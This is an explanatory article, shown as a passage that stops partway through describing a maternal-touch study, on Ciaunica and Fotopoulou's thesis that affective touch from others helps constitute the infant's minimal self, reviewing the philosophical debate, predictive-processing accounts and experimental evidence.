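# Ciaunica and Fotopoulou on "the touched self": affective touch and the origins of the bodily self

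## What did Ciaunica and Fotopoulou claim about touch and the self?

The minimal self is the most basic form of selfhood, present in experience before any reflection, language or life story. Someone who burns a finger immediately feels the pain as their own, without having to work out whose it is. Philosophers, developmental psychologists and psychoanalysts have long disagreed about whether this basic selfhood belongs to each individual from the start or depends on other people. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou (2017) argued in *The touched self* that other people's bodies, in physical contact with the infant's, help to make up even the infant's minimal self.

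Anna Ciaunica is a philosopher who has worked at the University of Porto and University College London. Aikaterini Fotopoulou is a psychologist at University College London who studies how people come to feel their bodies as their own, partly through neurological patients who have lost that feeling. Their chapter appeared in *Embodiment, Enaction, and Culture*, a collection that Christoph Durt, Thomas Fuchs and Christian Tewes edited for MIT Press at the end of a European research network on embodiment and social understanding. Its subtitle includes their term "proximal intersubjectivity", which means relating to others through bodily closeness and contact rather than seeing them at a distance.

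Ciaunica and Fotopoulou's 2017 chapter shares its main title with *The Touched Self* (2016), a chapter by Gentsch, Crucianelli and colleagues, including Fotopoulou. The 2016 chapter mostly reviews experiments and patient studies on touch and body awareness. The philosophical thesis, and the dispute it started, came from the 2017 chapter.

### Built in or acquired?

On one side of the debate, Dan Zahavi, Shaun Gallagher and Dorothée Legrand hold different versions of the view that a minimal self is built into experience. All three work in the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience as people live through it. In Zahavi's version, the thinnest, someone who tastes coffee experiences the taste as something she is tasting, without having to think about herself. He calls this feature for-me-ness. Daly (2017), in *C. Durt, T. Fuchs, C. Tewes, Embodiment, enaction, culture*, quotes his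 claim that experiences "necessarily come with first-personal givenness". Legrand puts more weight on the body. On her view, a person reaching for a door handle is aware of her arm without thinking about it.

On the other side, Ciaunica and Fotopoulou place the psychoanalyst Peter Fonagy, the psychologist Wolfgang Prinz and the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid. This camp holds that children acquire selfhood later, through exchanges with the people around them. Schmid fits this description awkwardly because his claim, as Daly reports it, is about what is basic rather than what children learn later: an awareness of "us" comes before any experience of oneself or of another person.

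Nobody in this debate denies that society shapes people. In The Brains Blog's *The Interpersonal Self* (2015), even Zahavi accepts that culture and language help form a self rich in norms and narrative. He places this self at one end of a scale and the bare first-person perspective, which he calls important but pre-social, at the other. The disagreement is about that first-person perspective. Tewes, Durt and Fuchs, in *Introduction*, frame the question as whether relations with others play a founding role for selfhood "at every level of experience".

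Developmental psychologists have argued over a version of the same question. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017) describe the two sides in *Mentalizing homeostasis*, a paper that takes the chapter's idea further. Jean Piaget and Donald Winnicott thought that young infants do not yet separate themselves from their caregivers. Andrew Meltzoff, who studied imitation in infants, and Daniel Stern, who studied emotional attunement, thought that infants make a rudimentary separation early on. Psychologists who hold the first view have to explain how children come to separate themselves from their caregivers, while those who hold the second have to explain how one mind gets to know another that it cannot perceive.

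### From looking to touching

Ciaunica and Fotopoulou object that both camps picture self and other as two parties who see each other across a distance. The camps disagree about which came first, the parties or the exchange between them. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou call such models "detached" and visuo-spatial. In their view, an experiencing subject is not, in the first place, someone facing another subject over "there".

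The picture is easy to find in some of the literature, such as the traditional view that people become aware of themselves when they can see themselves as others do, for instance in a mirror. In *Whatever Next and Close to My Self*, Ciaunica, Roepstorff and colleagues (2021) later spelled out the developmental objection, which is that infants know other people's bodies through skin contact well before they meet other people's minds through faces and gaze. The charge is harder to sustain against Zahavi, because an itch has for-me-ness as much as a sight does, and for-me-ness is not defined in terms of distance. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris make a more modest version of the charge that is easier to defend. They claim that neglect of touch, pain and interoception "at least partly" fuels the old divisions.

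Starting from touch changes what a theory of the self has to explain. Touching another person's skin always means being touched in return, whereas a person can watch someone without being seen. Touch also gives information in two directions. A person who lays a hand on a cold wall feels both the wall and the hand getting cold, an idea that Ciaunica and colleagues take from the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. An infant asleep on a parent's chest senses warmth, pressure, smell and the rise and fall of breathing, with no distance between the two bodies, which produce these sensations together. A theory then has to explain how the infant sorts the sensations into "me" and "not me", rather than how an already formed self reaches another one.

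### The vocabulary of touch

Interoception is the perception of the body's physiological condition, such as hunger or a pounding heart. Exteroception is the perception of the outside world through senses such as sight and hearing.

Affective touch is slow, gentle, caress-like touch that people usually feel as pleasant, such as a parent stroking a child's back. Discriminative touch serves to identify objects, such as a key at the bottom of a bag. Birznieks (2025), in *C‐tactile afferents*, explains that the two rely on different nerve fibres. Discriminative touch uses thick fibres with an insulating sheath. Affective touch uses C-tactile afferents, or CT afferents, which are thin, have no sheath and lie mainly in hairy skin, such as that of the forearm. They respond best to stroking at roughly 1 to 10 centimetres per second, which is about the speed of a hand that takes five seconds to move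 from elbow to wrist. Their signals travel at only about a metre per second, according to *The role of affective touch in mental illness*, a systematic review from 2025. Birznieks holds that CT afferents evoke no specific conscious sensation of touch and contribute to its emotional side in the background.

Body ownership is the feeling that a body part or a sensation is one's own. It is so constant that people notice it mostly when it falters, as when someone wakes with a numb arm that feels like an object. Brain damage can remove the feeling for much longer. Gentsch and colleagues describe patients with injuries to the right half of the brain who feel that their left arm belongs to someone else.

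The self-other distinction is the ability to tell whether something belongs to or comes from oneself or someone else. A person who brushes against a foot in a dark bed knows at once whether it is her own, because if it is, she also feels the contact in that foot.

The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig and the researchers who followed him class pleasant touch as interoception rather than exteroception, even though the hand that strokes is outside the body. One of their reasons is anatomical. Gentsch and colleagues trace the signals of the CT afferents to the posterior insula, a region of cortex that also receives signals about pain, temperature and the state of the internal organs. Signals from discriminative touch go instead to the primary somatosensory cortex.

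The other reason is that the signal is about the body's own condition. A hot stove is outside the body too, but the pain it causes is about the condition of the hand. According to *Affective touch and attachment style modulate pain*, pain and pleasant touch on the skin are counterparts, with pain signalling threat to the organism and pleasant touch signalling safety. An older definition of interoception, the perception of the body from within, was based on where the stimulus comes from, while the newer one is based on whose condition the signal is about. The distinction is blurred because the skin provides information about both the body and the outside world at once, which *The Role of the Skin in Interoception* gives as a likely reason why researchers overlooked skin signals for so long.

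Classifying a caress as interoception matters to the argument because several of the researchers whom Gentsch and colleagues cite place interoception at the core of selfhood. If the classification is right, another person can act directly on the signals from which that core arises. A theorist who reserves the word for signals from the heart, lungs and gut could accept every finding about CT afferents and still deny that touch gives other people this direct influence. But the argument does not depend only on the classification, since a person who feeds and warms a baby changes its hunger and temperature however interoception is defined.

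### The thesis in three steps

The chapter's argument comes down to three claims:

1. The minimal self depends on the organising of bodily signals into distinct experiences.
2. In early infancy this organising needs contact with other bodies.
3. Those other bodies therefore co-constitute the minimal self.

This organising depends on what Ciaunica and Fotopoulou call amodal properties, which are features that more than one sense can pick up. Rhythm is one example, since a baby can feel a steady patting on its back and hear the same beat. Such matches help to bind separate signals into one experience, and Fotopoulou explains the binding through a theory that the brain works by making predictions. Many scientists who study the bodily self would accept that it depends on a process like this, but a follower of Zahavi has less reason to. Even if sensations reached an infant as an unsorted blur,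 the blur would still be that infant's, and for-me-ness requires no more than that. The opening claim therefore already favours a thicker idea of the minimal self than the thinnest one available.

Ciaunica and Fotopoulou argue that newborns need contact because they are helpless. An adult who feels cold can get a coat, but a newborn's motor system is too immature for that, so someone has to pick it up and hold it. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris explain this in terms of homeostasis, which means keeping temperature, energy and the like within the limits of survival. Because human infants cannot do this alone, they have many close bodily interactions, especially ones that affect interoception. The two authors see a trace of this dependence in older children. A child who scrapes her knee in the playground often turns to her parent and waits for the parent's reaction before reacting herself.

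Touch accompanies the early development of every child who lives, because an infant whom nobody touches will die. But this doesn't show that infants use touch to organise signals. Infants also need oxygen at every moment, and no one concludes that oxygen teaches them where their bodies end. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou therefore need a mechanism by which being held and stroked helps to organise the signals.

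### Causing and constituting

The verb in the last of the three claims led to most of the later trouble. Causing something means bringing it about or influencing it, while constituting something means being part of what it is. For example, masons build a stone arch over a wooden frame, which holds up the stones until the last one is in place, and then remove the frame. The arch could not have been built without the frame, but the frame is not part of the arch, as the stones are.

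De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, refined the distinction for social life by separating contextual, enabling and constitutive roles. Froese (2019) explains how these differ in *Book Review*, a review of the MIT Press volume. Interaction is mere context if it supplies more input to a brain that produces the capacity on its own. It enables a capacity if the person could not have or exercise it otherwise, just as the masons needed their frame to build. It constitutes the capacity only if it is one of the capacity's parts.

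Ciaunica and Fotopoulou write that interactive experiences such as skin-to-skin touch are "necessary" for the organising of signals in infancy. This is an enabling claim, since something can be necessary for the self to develop without being part of it. Their conclusion, that other bodies co-constitute the minimal self, is stronger. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris offer a way to bridge the difference. In their account, the same principles govern how the brain handles signals from its own body and signals from bodies close by, so an infant's model of its body can include other bodies. If that is right, the parent's body supplies part of what makes up the infant's self. A sceptic will answer that the signals are the infant's own nerve signals and that the parent's hand only sets them off. The contact of early infancy also ends, and it is not obvious how a touch that stopped decades ago can be part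 of an adult's self now.

Fotopoulou and Tsakiris describe the effect of other people on the self in both causal and constitutive terms. They write that interactions with others "shape" or "sculpt" the minimal self, which implies causation, but elsewhere in the same paper they say that at least part of our embodied subjectivity is "interpersonally constituted". Reviewers of the 2017 volume were divided between the same two readings. Froese counts Ciaunica and Fotopoulou's chapter among the radical proposals, on which the individual self has no primacy and emerges together with others from the beginning. Huebner (2017), in *Embodiment, Enaction, and Culture*, describes the role they give affective touch as causal. He adds that their conclusion would not follow even if other people did construct the bodily self, because the subjective character of experience might still not depend on other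 people. Zahavi's reply, printed directly after the chapter, also defends a self so minimal that it precedes any contact with others.

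## How could being touched by someone else give an infant a sense of its own body?

Ciaunica and Fotopoulou propose that infants use amodal properties such as timing, place and rhythm to sort the signals they receive in a parent's arms into "me" and "not me". When a baby kicks and sees a leg move at the same moment and in the same direction, the match is good evidence that the leg is its own. If the leg moves a second late, it probably isn't. The leg looks the same in both cases, so the baby could not tell by sight alone whose it is.

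A newborn controls its movements too poorly to produce many such matches by itself. Other people supply much of the patterned input by rocking the baby, patting it or bouncing it in time to a song. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou single out contact that has effects both "within" and "on" the body's boundaries. A hand resting on a baby's stomach, for example, presses on the skin and warms and settles the baby.

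Fotopoulou and Tsakiris added detail to this outline in *Mentalizing homeostasis*, which cites the chapter throughout. The prediction model and the arguments about caresses and feeding come from that paper, which Ciaunica did not co-write.

### Prediction, error and weight

Fotopoulou and Tsakiris build on the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A human body survives only within a narrow range of conditions, yet the brain has only noisy signals from which to work out what is happening to it. On Friston's theory, the brain keeps a model of the likely causes of its signals and uses the model to predict which signals will come next. The difference between the signal that arrives and the one that the brain predicted is the prediction error. None of this has to be conscious. In its simplest form, learning from an error works like this:

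revised prediction = old prediction + weight × prediction error

The weight depends on precision, which is the reliability of a signal or prediction, calculated as one divided by its variance. In the simplest case, the weight is the signal's precision divided by the sum of the signal's precision and the prediction's precision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infant's brain predicts a skin temperature of 33°C on the infant's back, and a parent's hand warms the skin to 35°C. The error is 2 degrees. If signal and prediction each have a variance of 1, the error gets a weight of 0.5 and the prediction rises to 34°C. If the signal is noisier, with a variance of 9, the weight falls to 0.1 and the prediction rises only a fifth as much, to 33.2°C, although the hand is just as warm.

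Friston's formal version starts from surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the brain's model gives to its signals. The brain cannot calculate surprise directly. According to the theory, it instead reduces free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and that, under certain assumptions, amounts to the prediction error.

The brain can also remove an error by changing the signal rather than the prediction. Friston calls this active inference. An adult who expects to be warm but feels cold can walk until they feel warm.

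Fotopoulou calls the process of building such models from bodily signals "embodied mentalization". Psychologists normally use "mentalization" for working out what someone thinks or feels. She chose the word because she believes this later skill grows out of the bodily process, though that process involves no mind-reading. On this view, an infant's own body is something like a well-supported hypothesis. The infant feels a touch when a spoon lands on its hand but nothing when the spoon lands on a table, and its body is whatever most reliably produces such feelings.

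Friston's framework is so general that almost any behaviour fits it. The argument about touch depends only on the more modest claim that infants learn which signals go together and give more weight to the reliable ones.

### One caress, two nerve routes

Suppose a mother slowly strokes her baby's arm from wrist to shoulder. Thick, fast nerve fibres carry information about where the hand is, how quickly it moves and how soft it feels. CT afferents carry slower signals that contribute to the calming effect of the stroke. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris point out that a single stimulus produces both sets of signals, so they must share a time and place. The brain should therefore bind them into one experience, in which something soft moves outside the body while the body grows calmer. Because both happen at the skin, the infant might, after thousands of caresses, come to experience its skin as the boundary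 between its body and the world.

Fotopoulou and Tsakiris write that they "speculate" here, and their reasoning has a gap. Binding would explain why a caress feels like one event, but not why the infant should divide that event into an inside and an outside. Some contrast would help the infant make that division. For instance, when the baby rubs its own arm, it feels the contact in both its hand and its arm, but when its mother rubs the arm, it feels the contact only in the arm.

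The claim that the two signals coincide also needs checking, because CT signals travel at only about a metre per second. In *A topographical and physiological exploration of C-tactile afferents*, Löken, Backlund Wasling and colleagues (2022) measured this speed in adults. In *Association Between Head Circumference Growth and Peripheral Nerve Cross-Sectional Area Growth*, Bürke, Jansen and colleagues (2025) cite a speed of 20 to 25 metres per second for the fast fibres of newborns. That speed roughly doubles by the age of two as the fibres gain insulation.

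An arm length of 20 centimetres is a reasonable assumption for a baby a few months old. If infant CT afferents are about as fast as adult ones, a signal from the wrist takes these times to reach the shoulder:

- CT afferents: 0.20 m ÷ 1 m/s = 200 milliseconds
- fast fibres: 0.20 m ÷ 25 m/s = 8 milliseconds

The two signals start at the skin at the same time, but the slow one reaches the brain about 190 milliseconds after the fast one.

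This delay would be a serious problem for a quick tap, because the fast signal could end before the slow one arrived. But in a caress at 3 centimetres per second, the mother's hand takes almost seven seconds to travel the length of the arm, and the two signals overlap for nearly all of that time. The slow signal lags a fifth of a second behind the fast one, and the hand moves only about 6 millimetres in that time.

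CT afferents can also keep firing after a touch ends. Löken and colleagues found this in 11 of the 35 they recorded in the arm, one of which fired for several seconds after the brush had left the skin. Any binding must therefore rely on a rough overlap in time, unless the brain learns the delay. Learning it is not simple, because the delay is shorter near the shoulder and increases as the child grows. In *Sensory nerve conduction studies in infants, children and teenagers*, Frenzel, Baum and colleagues (2024) measured a speed of about 60 metres per second in the fast fibres of one arm nerve in teenagers. At that speed, the CT signal would lag the fast one by almost 600 milliseconds over the length of a 60-centimetre arm.

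The argument still holds if "at the same time" means "during the same stroke". On Birznieks's account, CT afferents work in the background, so the baby feels one stroke and its mood changes along with it, rather than feeling a second stroke later.

### One feeding

Even a feeling that starts inside the body, such as hunger, may depend on other people. When the blood sugar of a baby a few weeks old falls, its hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that monitors the body's needs, detects the drop. An adult would eat. The baby can only cry and kick, which doesn't raise its blood sugar. Its father hears the crying, picks it up, tries a clean nappy and then offers a bottle. The baby's blood sugar rises and it stops crying.

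Fotopoulou and Tsakiris argue that infants learn what hunger is through repeated care. At first the baby can't tell one kind of distress from another. It then learns that one kind ends with milk and another with a blanket. The infant can suck, shiver and sweat, but it can't feed itself or get warm unaided, so it needs the caregiver's response to test its predictions about these states. The caregiver is learning too, since he or she doesn't know at first which cry means what. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris expect that infants whose caregivers respond consistently will later be better at noticing their internal states. When they wrote, no study had followed children over time to test this.

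Ciaunica and Fotopoulou conclude that feelings such as hunger, cold and relief have social origins. The feeding example does not quite establish this, because the infant learns from the arrival of milk and could learn the same thing from a machine that delivered a bottle at every cry. The best reply is that a person who brings milk always brings other sensations too, such as arms, a smell, a voice and often some rocking, and the infant learns all of these together with the relief. That makes it likely that hunger and other people's bodies are closely connected in nearly every infant's experience, but it doesn't show that they have to be.

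### Merging and separating

If infants learn their own bodies by binding signals that occur together, they should sometimes confuse an attentive parent's signals with their own. When a father giggles as he tickles his baby, the baby feels the tickling and hears the giggling at the same moment. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris suggest that the baby may bind the two as a frequent experience of its own body. It may also bind the position of its limbs with the smell of the father holding it. At such moments, the infant's model of its own body includes part of someone else's.

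The match between the father's behavior and the baby's sensations doesn't last. The father stops giggling to answer the phone while the baby's stomach still tingles. He is slow to notice that the baby is cold, or he offers a bottle when it wants to sleep. Each mismatch produces a prediction error, and the father's signals are less reliable than those from the baby's own body. Over time, this difference could let the baby distinguish its body from his.

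Fotopoulou and Tsakiris connect this with two ideas from psychoanalysis. Winnicott held that care only has to be "good enough", and Fonagy held that parents "mark" their mirroring. For example, a mother may exaggerate a sad face so that her baby can tell it shows the baby's sadness, not hers.

The idea that the same contact both merges and separates self and other is attractive, but it makes the theory hard to test. If synchrony blurs the boundary and mismatch sharpens it, almost any infant behaviour will fit the theory until someone specifies how much mismatch has which effect. The theory also assumes that infants already have a rudimentary self-other distinction. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris accept that an infant has one if it can detect a match between its kicks and a moving leg. Caregivers would then complicate and refine this distinction, but it is less clear that they create it.

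Some of the practice may begin before birth. Ciaunica and colleagues report that fetuses touch their own lips, cheeks and ears, and move differently depending on whether they are touching themselves, the placenta or a twin. In an ultrasound study of five pairs of twins, the fetuses were already aiming movements at each other in the 14th week, and these made up a larger share of their movements by the 18th. Ciaunica and colleagues take such findings as evidence that touch comes before vision, and they stress that everyone's life begins inside another person's body. But a fetus that touches its own cheek also produces matched signals without anyone's help, which fits the view that a bodily self can begin without a caregiver.

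### Bodies before thoughts

Fonagy and his colleagues hold that parents shape a child's self by reading the child's mind and reflecting it back. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris don't deny that this happens, but they place it later in development. They argue that the minimal self depends on a caregiver being physically present and providing some basic care. An infant whose parent is distracted would still develop a minimal self "of some quality", even if the distraction affected the infant's personality.

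Their main example is a 2013 experiment on how mothers calm their babies. *The calming effect of maternal carrying in different mammalian species* (Esposito, Setoh and colleagues, 2015) describes how twelve mothers of infants under six months old alternated between sitting with the baby in their arms and walking with it, for about 20 seconds at a time, while the researchers recorded the baby's crying, movement and heartbeat. When the mothers walked, the babies cried and moved less, and their hearts quickly slowed. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris reason that a mother doesn't understand her baby any better when she walks than when she sits, so the effect must come from what her body is doing.

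The researchers studied only mothers but believed that any primary caregiver could have the same effect, according to RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute where some of them worked. A follow-up confirmed the pattern over longer periods. RIKEN's *Walk then sit* (2022) reports that after five minutes of walking, all the crying babies had stopped and about half were asleep. When mothers sat and held crying babies, the crying continued and heart rates tended to rise.

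These results support the claim that a caregiver can calm an infant without reading its mind. They are weaker evidence about touch, because the mothers held their babies in both conditions and only the walking differed. Still, touch seems to be part of the effect. Mouse pups also grow calm when their mothers carry them, and Esposito and colleagues found that this response requires both touch and the pups' sense of their own body's position. In the 2022 study, the moment of separation from their mother's body disturbed sleeping babies most.

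Calming a baby is also different from teaching it where its body ends. The effect that Esposito and colleagues describe lasts only as long as the walking. They also recount three earlier trials of extra daily carrying, of which the first, with 99 mothers and infants, found that it reduced crying and the two later ones found no difference. Those trials relied on parents' diaries and didn't separate walking from holding, so they are a poor test of whether carrying has lasting effects. But the idea that a calmer heartbeat leads to a lasting model of the body still rests on theory.

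### Touch in the background

Adults seldom notice most of the touch they feel. Ciaunica, Fotopoulou, Andreas Roepstorff and Bruna Petreca wrote a 2021 paper on this. Ciaunica drafted it, Petreca contributed to the part on clothing, and Fotopoulou and Roepstorff commented on the final draft.

They call touch a "transparent" sense, like a clean window through which people see the garden and not the glass. Someone absorbed in a film doesn't notice the chair against her back, though she can attend to it at any moment. The firing of her nerve cells doesn't meet their definition of transparent, because she can never attend to it. Touch fits the definition especially well because some part of the skin is always in contact with something. Ciaunica and colleagues propose that this constant background of touch supports the sense of being a self and of being present in a real world.

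Most of what touches an adult's skin is clothing, which Ciaunica and Fotopoulou describe as a "second skin". A blind person has to attend to the tip of a cane, and a carpenter to the point where hammer meets nail, but clothes work best when the wearer can forget them and notices them only when, say, a collar itches. On this view, the background of touch extends into the fabric. But fading from attention cannot be enough to make something part of the bodily self, since the hum of a refrigerator fades too. The better reason for including clothes in the bodily self is that they move with the body and help regulate its temperature.

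Ciaunica and colleagues then discuss depersonalization, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves and their bodies, and often from the world. In the window comparison, the glass has cracked and the person can no longer look straight through it. The condition affects 1 to 2 per cent of the population and typically begins before age 25. One patient described the feeling as "looking at the world from the back of my head". Another, whom Ciaunica and Fotopoulou had quoted in the 2017 chapter, sought physical contact with whoever was nearby when the feeling was strongest.

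From this they predict that active touch and moving in time with others should make people with depersonalization feel more real, while looking in a mirror should make them feel more estranged. Neither prediction had been tested by 2021. In a pilot exercise, participants had explored unfamiliar objects with their eyes closed and described what they felt, but the researchers had not yet tried this with people who have depersonalization.

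One patient's wish for contact doesn't show that a failure of touch caused their depersonalization. The condition often accompanies trauma, anxiety, panic or depression, any of which might disturb a person's sense of self in some other way. Someone who reaches for another person's hand can presumably still feel it, so a theory that traces depersonalization to touch has to explain what has changed in how the brain processes that signal.

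## What do experiments on affective touch show?

Researchers cannot raise one group of babies with caresses and another without, so they have tested parts of the argument separately, mostly on adults and with strokes that last seconds or minutes. When Ciaunica and Fotopoulou wrote their chapter, the main evidence came from experiments on the rubber hand illusion.

### A rubber hand

In the rubber hand illusion, a participant keeps one hand out of sight and looks at a lifelike rubber hand while an experimenter strokes both the hidden hand and the rubber one. Many people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs if the strokes are simultaneous, but the feeling is much weaker if they are out of time. Psychologists can use the illusion to vary the feeling of body ownership in the laboratory.

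*Bodily pleasure matters* (Crucianelli, Metcalf and colleagues, including Fotopoulou, 2013) was the first study to vary the speed of the strokes. The team tested 52 women and analysed the results of 49. About half the women looked at a rubber arm and the rest at an assistant's real arm. The experimenter brushed each woman's hidden forearm for three minutes at a time, either at 3 centimetres per second, which suits CT afferents, or at 18, which is too fast for them. Before and after each round, the women rated from −3 to +3 how much the arm they saw seemed to be their own, to be where their own arm was, and to be under their control.

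At the slow speed, matching strokes raised these ratings much more than mismatched strokes did, but matching made no detectable difference at the fast speed. Speed alone had no reliable effect either. Slow strokes therefore strengthened the illusion only when the women saw and felt them together, which is what a theory about binding signals would predict. Across both speeds, the changes were modest, with ratings rising by a median of 0.78 points after matching strokes and 0.16 after mismatched ones.

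People under the illusion often also feel their hidden hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is. Crucianelli and colleagues found that stroking speed had no effect on this error. *Pleasant touch moderates the subjective but not objective aspects of body perception*, another experiment from 2013, also found that slow strokes strengthened the feeling of ownership but did not shift the felt position of the hand. Crucianelli and colleagues suggest that interoceptive signals carry little information about location. A sceptic will reply that a wish to please the experimenter is more likely to affect reports of ownership than the position error.

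Critics of the illusion argue that it partly reflects suggestion. A participant who sees two brushes move together can guess what she ought to feel, and may then report it or even come to feel it. Mismatched strokes are a poor control for suggestion, because participants can guess that they ought not to feel the illusion. The effect of speed is harder to explain this way, because the women would have had to guess that slow strokes should strengthen the illusion only when the strokes matched.

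Slow strokes may have produced a stronger illusion partly because the seen and felt strokes matched better in time, an explanation that is harder to dismiss. The experimenter stroked 9-centimetre patches of skin by hand. If each stroke covered the whole patch, a slow stroke took three seconds and a fast one half a second. A timing error of a quarter of a second would then put the seen and felt touch out of step for half of a fast stroke but only a twelfth of a slow one.

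### Whole bodies and human hands

The minimal self is supposed to include a sense of being a body, which is more than a sense of owning an arm. Two teams have looked for the speed effect in whole-body illusions, with weaker results. In *Does affective touch influence the virtual reality full body illusion?* (2017), de Jong, Keizer and colleagues stroked participants' abdomens at 3 or 30 centimetres per second while the participants saw a virtual body. Slow and fast strokes had different effects in their first study but not in their second. The illusion still worked in the second study, since matching strokes produced more ownership than mismatched ones at both speeds.

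The other team included both Crucianelli and Fotopoulou. *The role of affective touch in whole-body embodiment remains equivocal* (Carey, Crucianelli and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which healthy women looked at a mannequin's body. The women found slow touch more pleasant than fast touch, but slow touch did not make the mannequin feel more like their own body. Carey and colleagues conclude that the benefit of affective touch may be limited to body parts. Findings for body parts also vary, and *Bliss in and Out of the Body* (Spaccasassi, Frigione and Maravita, 2021) describes the rubber hand results as "not univocal".

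These experiments also leave open whether the touch has to come from a person. In *Can impersonal touch replace interpersonal touch?*, Bae and Wallraven (2025) stroked the forearms of 45 adults at 3 centimetres per second, once with a flat hand and once with a copper plate at skin temperature. Average ownership of the rubber hand was 3.53 on a seven-point scale in both conditions, and average pleasantness was almost the same (4.47 for the hand and 4.36 for the plate). However, participants watched a human hand stroke the rubber one in both conditions, so they never saw an impersonal touch. The illusion was also weak, with average ownership ratings below the middle of the scale.

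Hazem, Beaurenaut and colleagues (2018), in *Social Contact Enhances Bodily Self-Awareness*, found an advantage for human touch. They showed 25 adults emotional pictures, asked how strongly their bodies had reacted and measured the actual reaction through the skin's electrical conductance. Ratings and measurements agreed slightly after the touch of a hand (an average correlation of about 0.11), but not after the touch of a brush or no touch. Hearing their own name had a similar effect on another 28 adults, as did eye contact in an earlier experiment by the same group. These results support the claim that other people affect bodily self-awareness, but they give less support to the claim that touch has a special place. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou object to theories built on looking, but eye contact was about as effective as the touch of a hand in these experiments.

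### The route from skin to brain

Part of the case for counting a caress as interoception is anatomical. Researchers had assumed that signals from CT afferents travel up the spinal cord in the spinothalamic tract, the pathway for pain, temperature and itch. Marshall, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Spinal signalling of C-fiber mediated pleasant touch in humans*, tested this assumption in 19 people with cancer. Doctors had used heat from an electrode to destroy the tract on one side, high in the neck, to relieve pain that drugs could not control.

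The researchers brushed the patients' forearms at 0.3, 3 and 30 centimetres per second before and after the operation. Afterwards, most patients could no longer feel warmth or cold on the affected side, and plant hairs that normally cause itching had no effect. Yet the patients found gentle brushing just as pleasant as before and still liked the middle speed best. Unexpectedly, strokes felt less intense, and sandpaper felt less rough and no longer unpleasant.

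Pleasant touch therefore does not need the pathway for pain and temperature, at least in adults. Marshall and colleagues think that CT signals mix with those of the fast fibres inside the spinal cord, and that enough information then travels up another route, probably the dorsal columns, which carry discriminative touch. They also consider that the patients may have learned over a lifetime which speeds feel good, and may now judge pleasantness from the fast fibres alone. People born without working C fibres, which include CT afferents, do not show the usual preference for the middle speed. CT afferents might therefore be necessary for acquiring the preference but not for keeping it. This would fit well with a theory about infancy.

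The patients were not typical, since all were taking opioids and 13 had received chemotherapy that can damage nerves. But each patient served as their own control, and temperature and pain thresholds in the tested skin had been normal before the operation.

Later work has further weakened the idea of a separate nerve pathway for pleasant touch. Case, Madian and colleagues (2023), in *Aβ-CT Affective Touch*, followed up the cancer study and found that the pleasantness of both stroking and deep pressure depends partly on the fast fibres. Bischoff, Meconi and Crucianelli (2026), in *Memories that touch deeply*, accept that affective touch cannot be reduced to CT afferents, since hugs and steady pressure can matter emotionally without activating those fibres much.

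This does not settle whether a caress counts as interoception. As Marshall and colleagues note, people are worse at perceiving slow brushing after a stroke damages the region around the posterior insula, so the link with that part of the brain still holds. The other reason for the classification also holds, because a caress affects the condition of the body however its signals travel. The finding is a greater problem for Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's account of the caress, in which the brain binds a signal about the outside world to a signal about the body. If the two signals mix in the spinal cord, some of the binding happens before they reach the brain, and it is less clear that an infant has two separate signals to compare.

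### Stroking infants

Infants cannot report whether a rubber hand feels like their own, so researchers measure where they look. In 2013 Maria Laura Filippetti and colleagues stroked newborns' faces while the babies watched a video of another baby's face being stroked. Even one-day-olds looked longer when the strokes they saw matched the ones they felt. The preference disappeared when the face was upside down, which suggests that the babies were responding to a body like theirs rather than to any two events that coincide. At that age, they had also had very little time to learn the match from a caregiver's touch.

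Della Longa, Filippetti and colleagues (2020), in *Synchrony of Caresses*, asked whether slow touch makes such matches easier to detect. They tested 50 five-month-olds in an Italian hospital. Each baby saw two videos of a face side by side, one of which ran six seconds behind the other, while an experimenter stroked the baby's forehead in time with one of them. Half the babies felt and saw a hand, and the other half a brush. The speed was 3 or 18 centimetres per second. With no preference, a baby would spend 50 per cent of its looking time on the matching video. The averages were:

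| | Slow stroke | Fast stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Brush | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| Hand | 48.7% | 48.6% |

Only the slow brush produced a preference. Della Longa and colleagues had expected the slow hand to work best, because it most resembles a parent's caress. They suggest that babies find a moving hand so interesting that they watched it whether or not it matched, and the babies in the hand group did look at the screen longer overall. This explanation is plausible, but the condition closest to ordinary care still gave no support to the thesis.

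The statistics are also fragile. The test of the slow brush treated about 170 trials from 25 babies as independent, although trials from the same baby tend to be similar. In a second analysis that accounted for this, the effect of speed still differed between brush and hand, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.044).

Evidence that slow stroking calms infants is more straightforward. Merle Fairhurst and colleagues found in 2014 that nine-month-olds' heart rates fell when someone brushed their skin at the speed CT afferents respond to most strongly. Della Longa and colleagues describe a later experiment in which nine-month-olds' heart rates fell more when a parent was present than when an experimenter was, again only at that speed. Neither result shows that the infants learned anything about the limits of their bodies.

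### How much mothers touch

All these experiments use a few minutes of touch, usually from a stranger. In *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self‐Related Multisensory Information in 5‐Month‐Olds*, Kollakowski, Pletti and Paulus (2025) asked whether infants whose mothers touch them more respond differently to the sight and feel of their own bodies. They cite Ciaunica and Fotopoulou's chapter as part of the study's theoretical basis, and no other experiment has tested the chapter's claim as directly.

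The study began with 118 mothers and their infants, who were five and a half months old on average. Each pair played on a blanket for ten minutes, the first five without toys. For those first five minutes, coders classified the mother's hand contact in every two-second segment as one of seven kinds, including affective, playful and incidental touch. Mothers touched their babies 62 per cent of the time. Affective touch, which the coders defined as slow, low in energy and emotionally close, took up only 10 per cent. The researchers also rated each mother's sensitivity, meaning how well she noticed and answered her baby's signals. In a separate face-to-face session, they measured contingency, or how reliably she responded within about a second.

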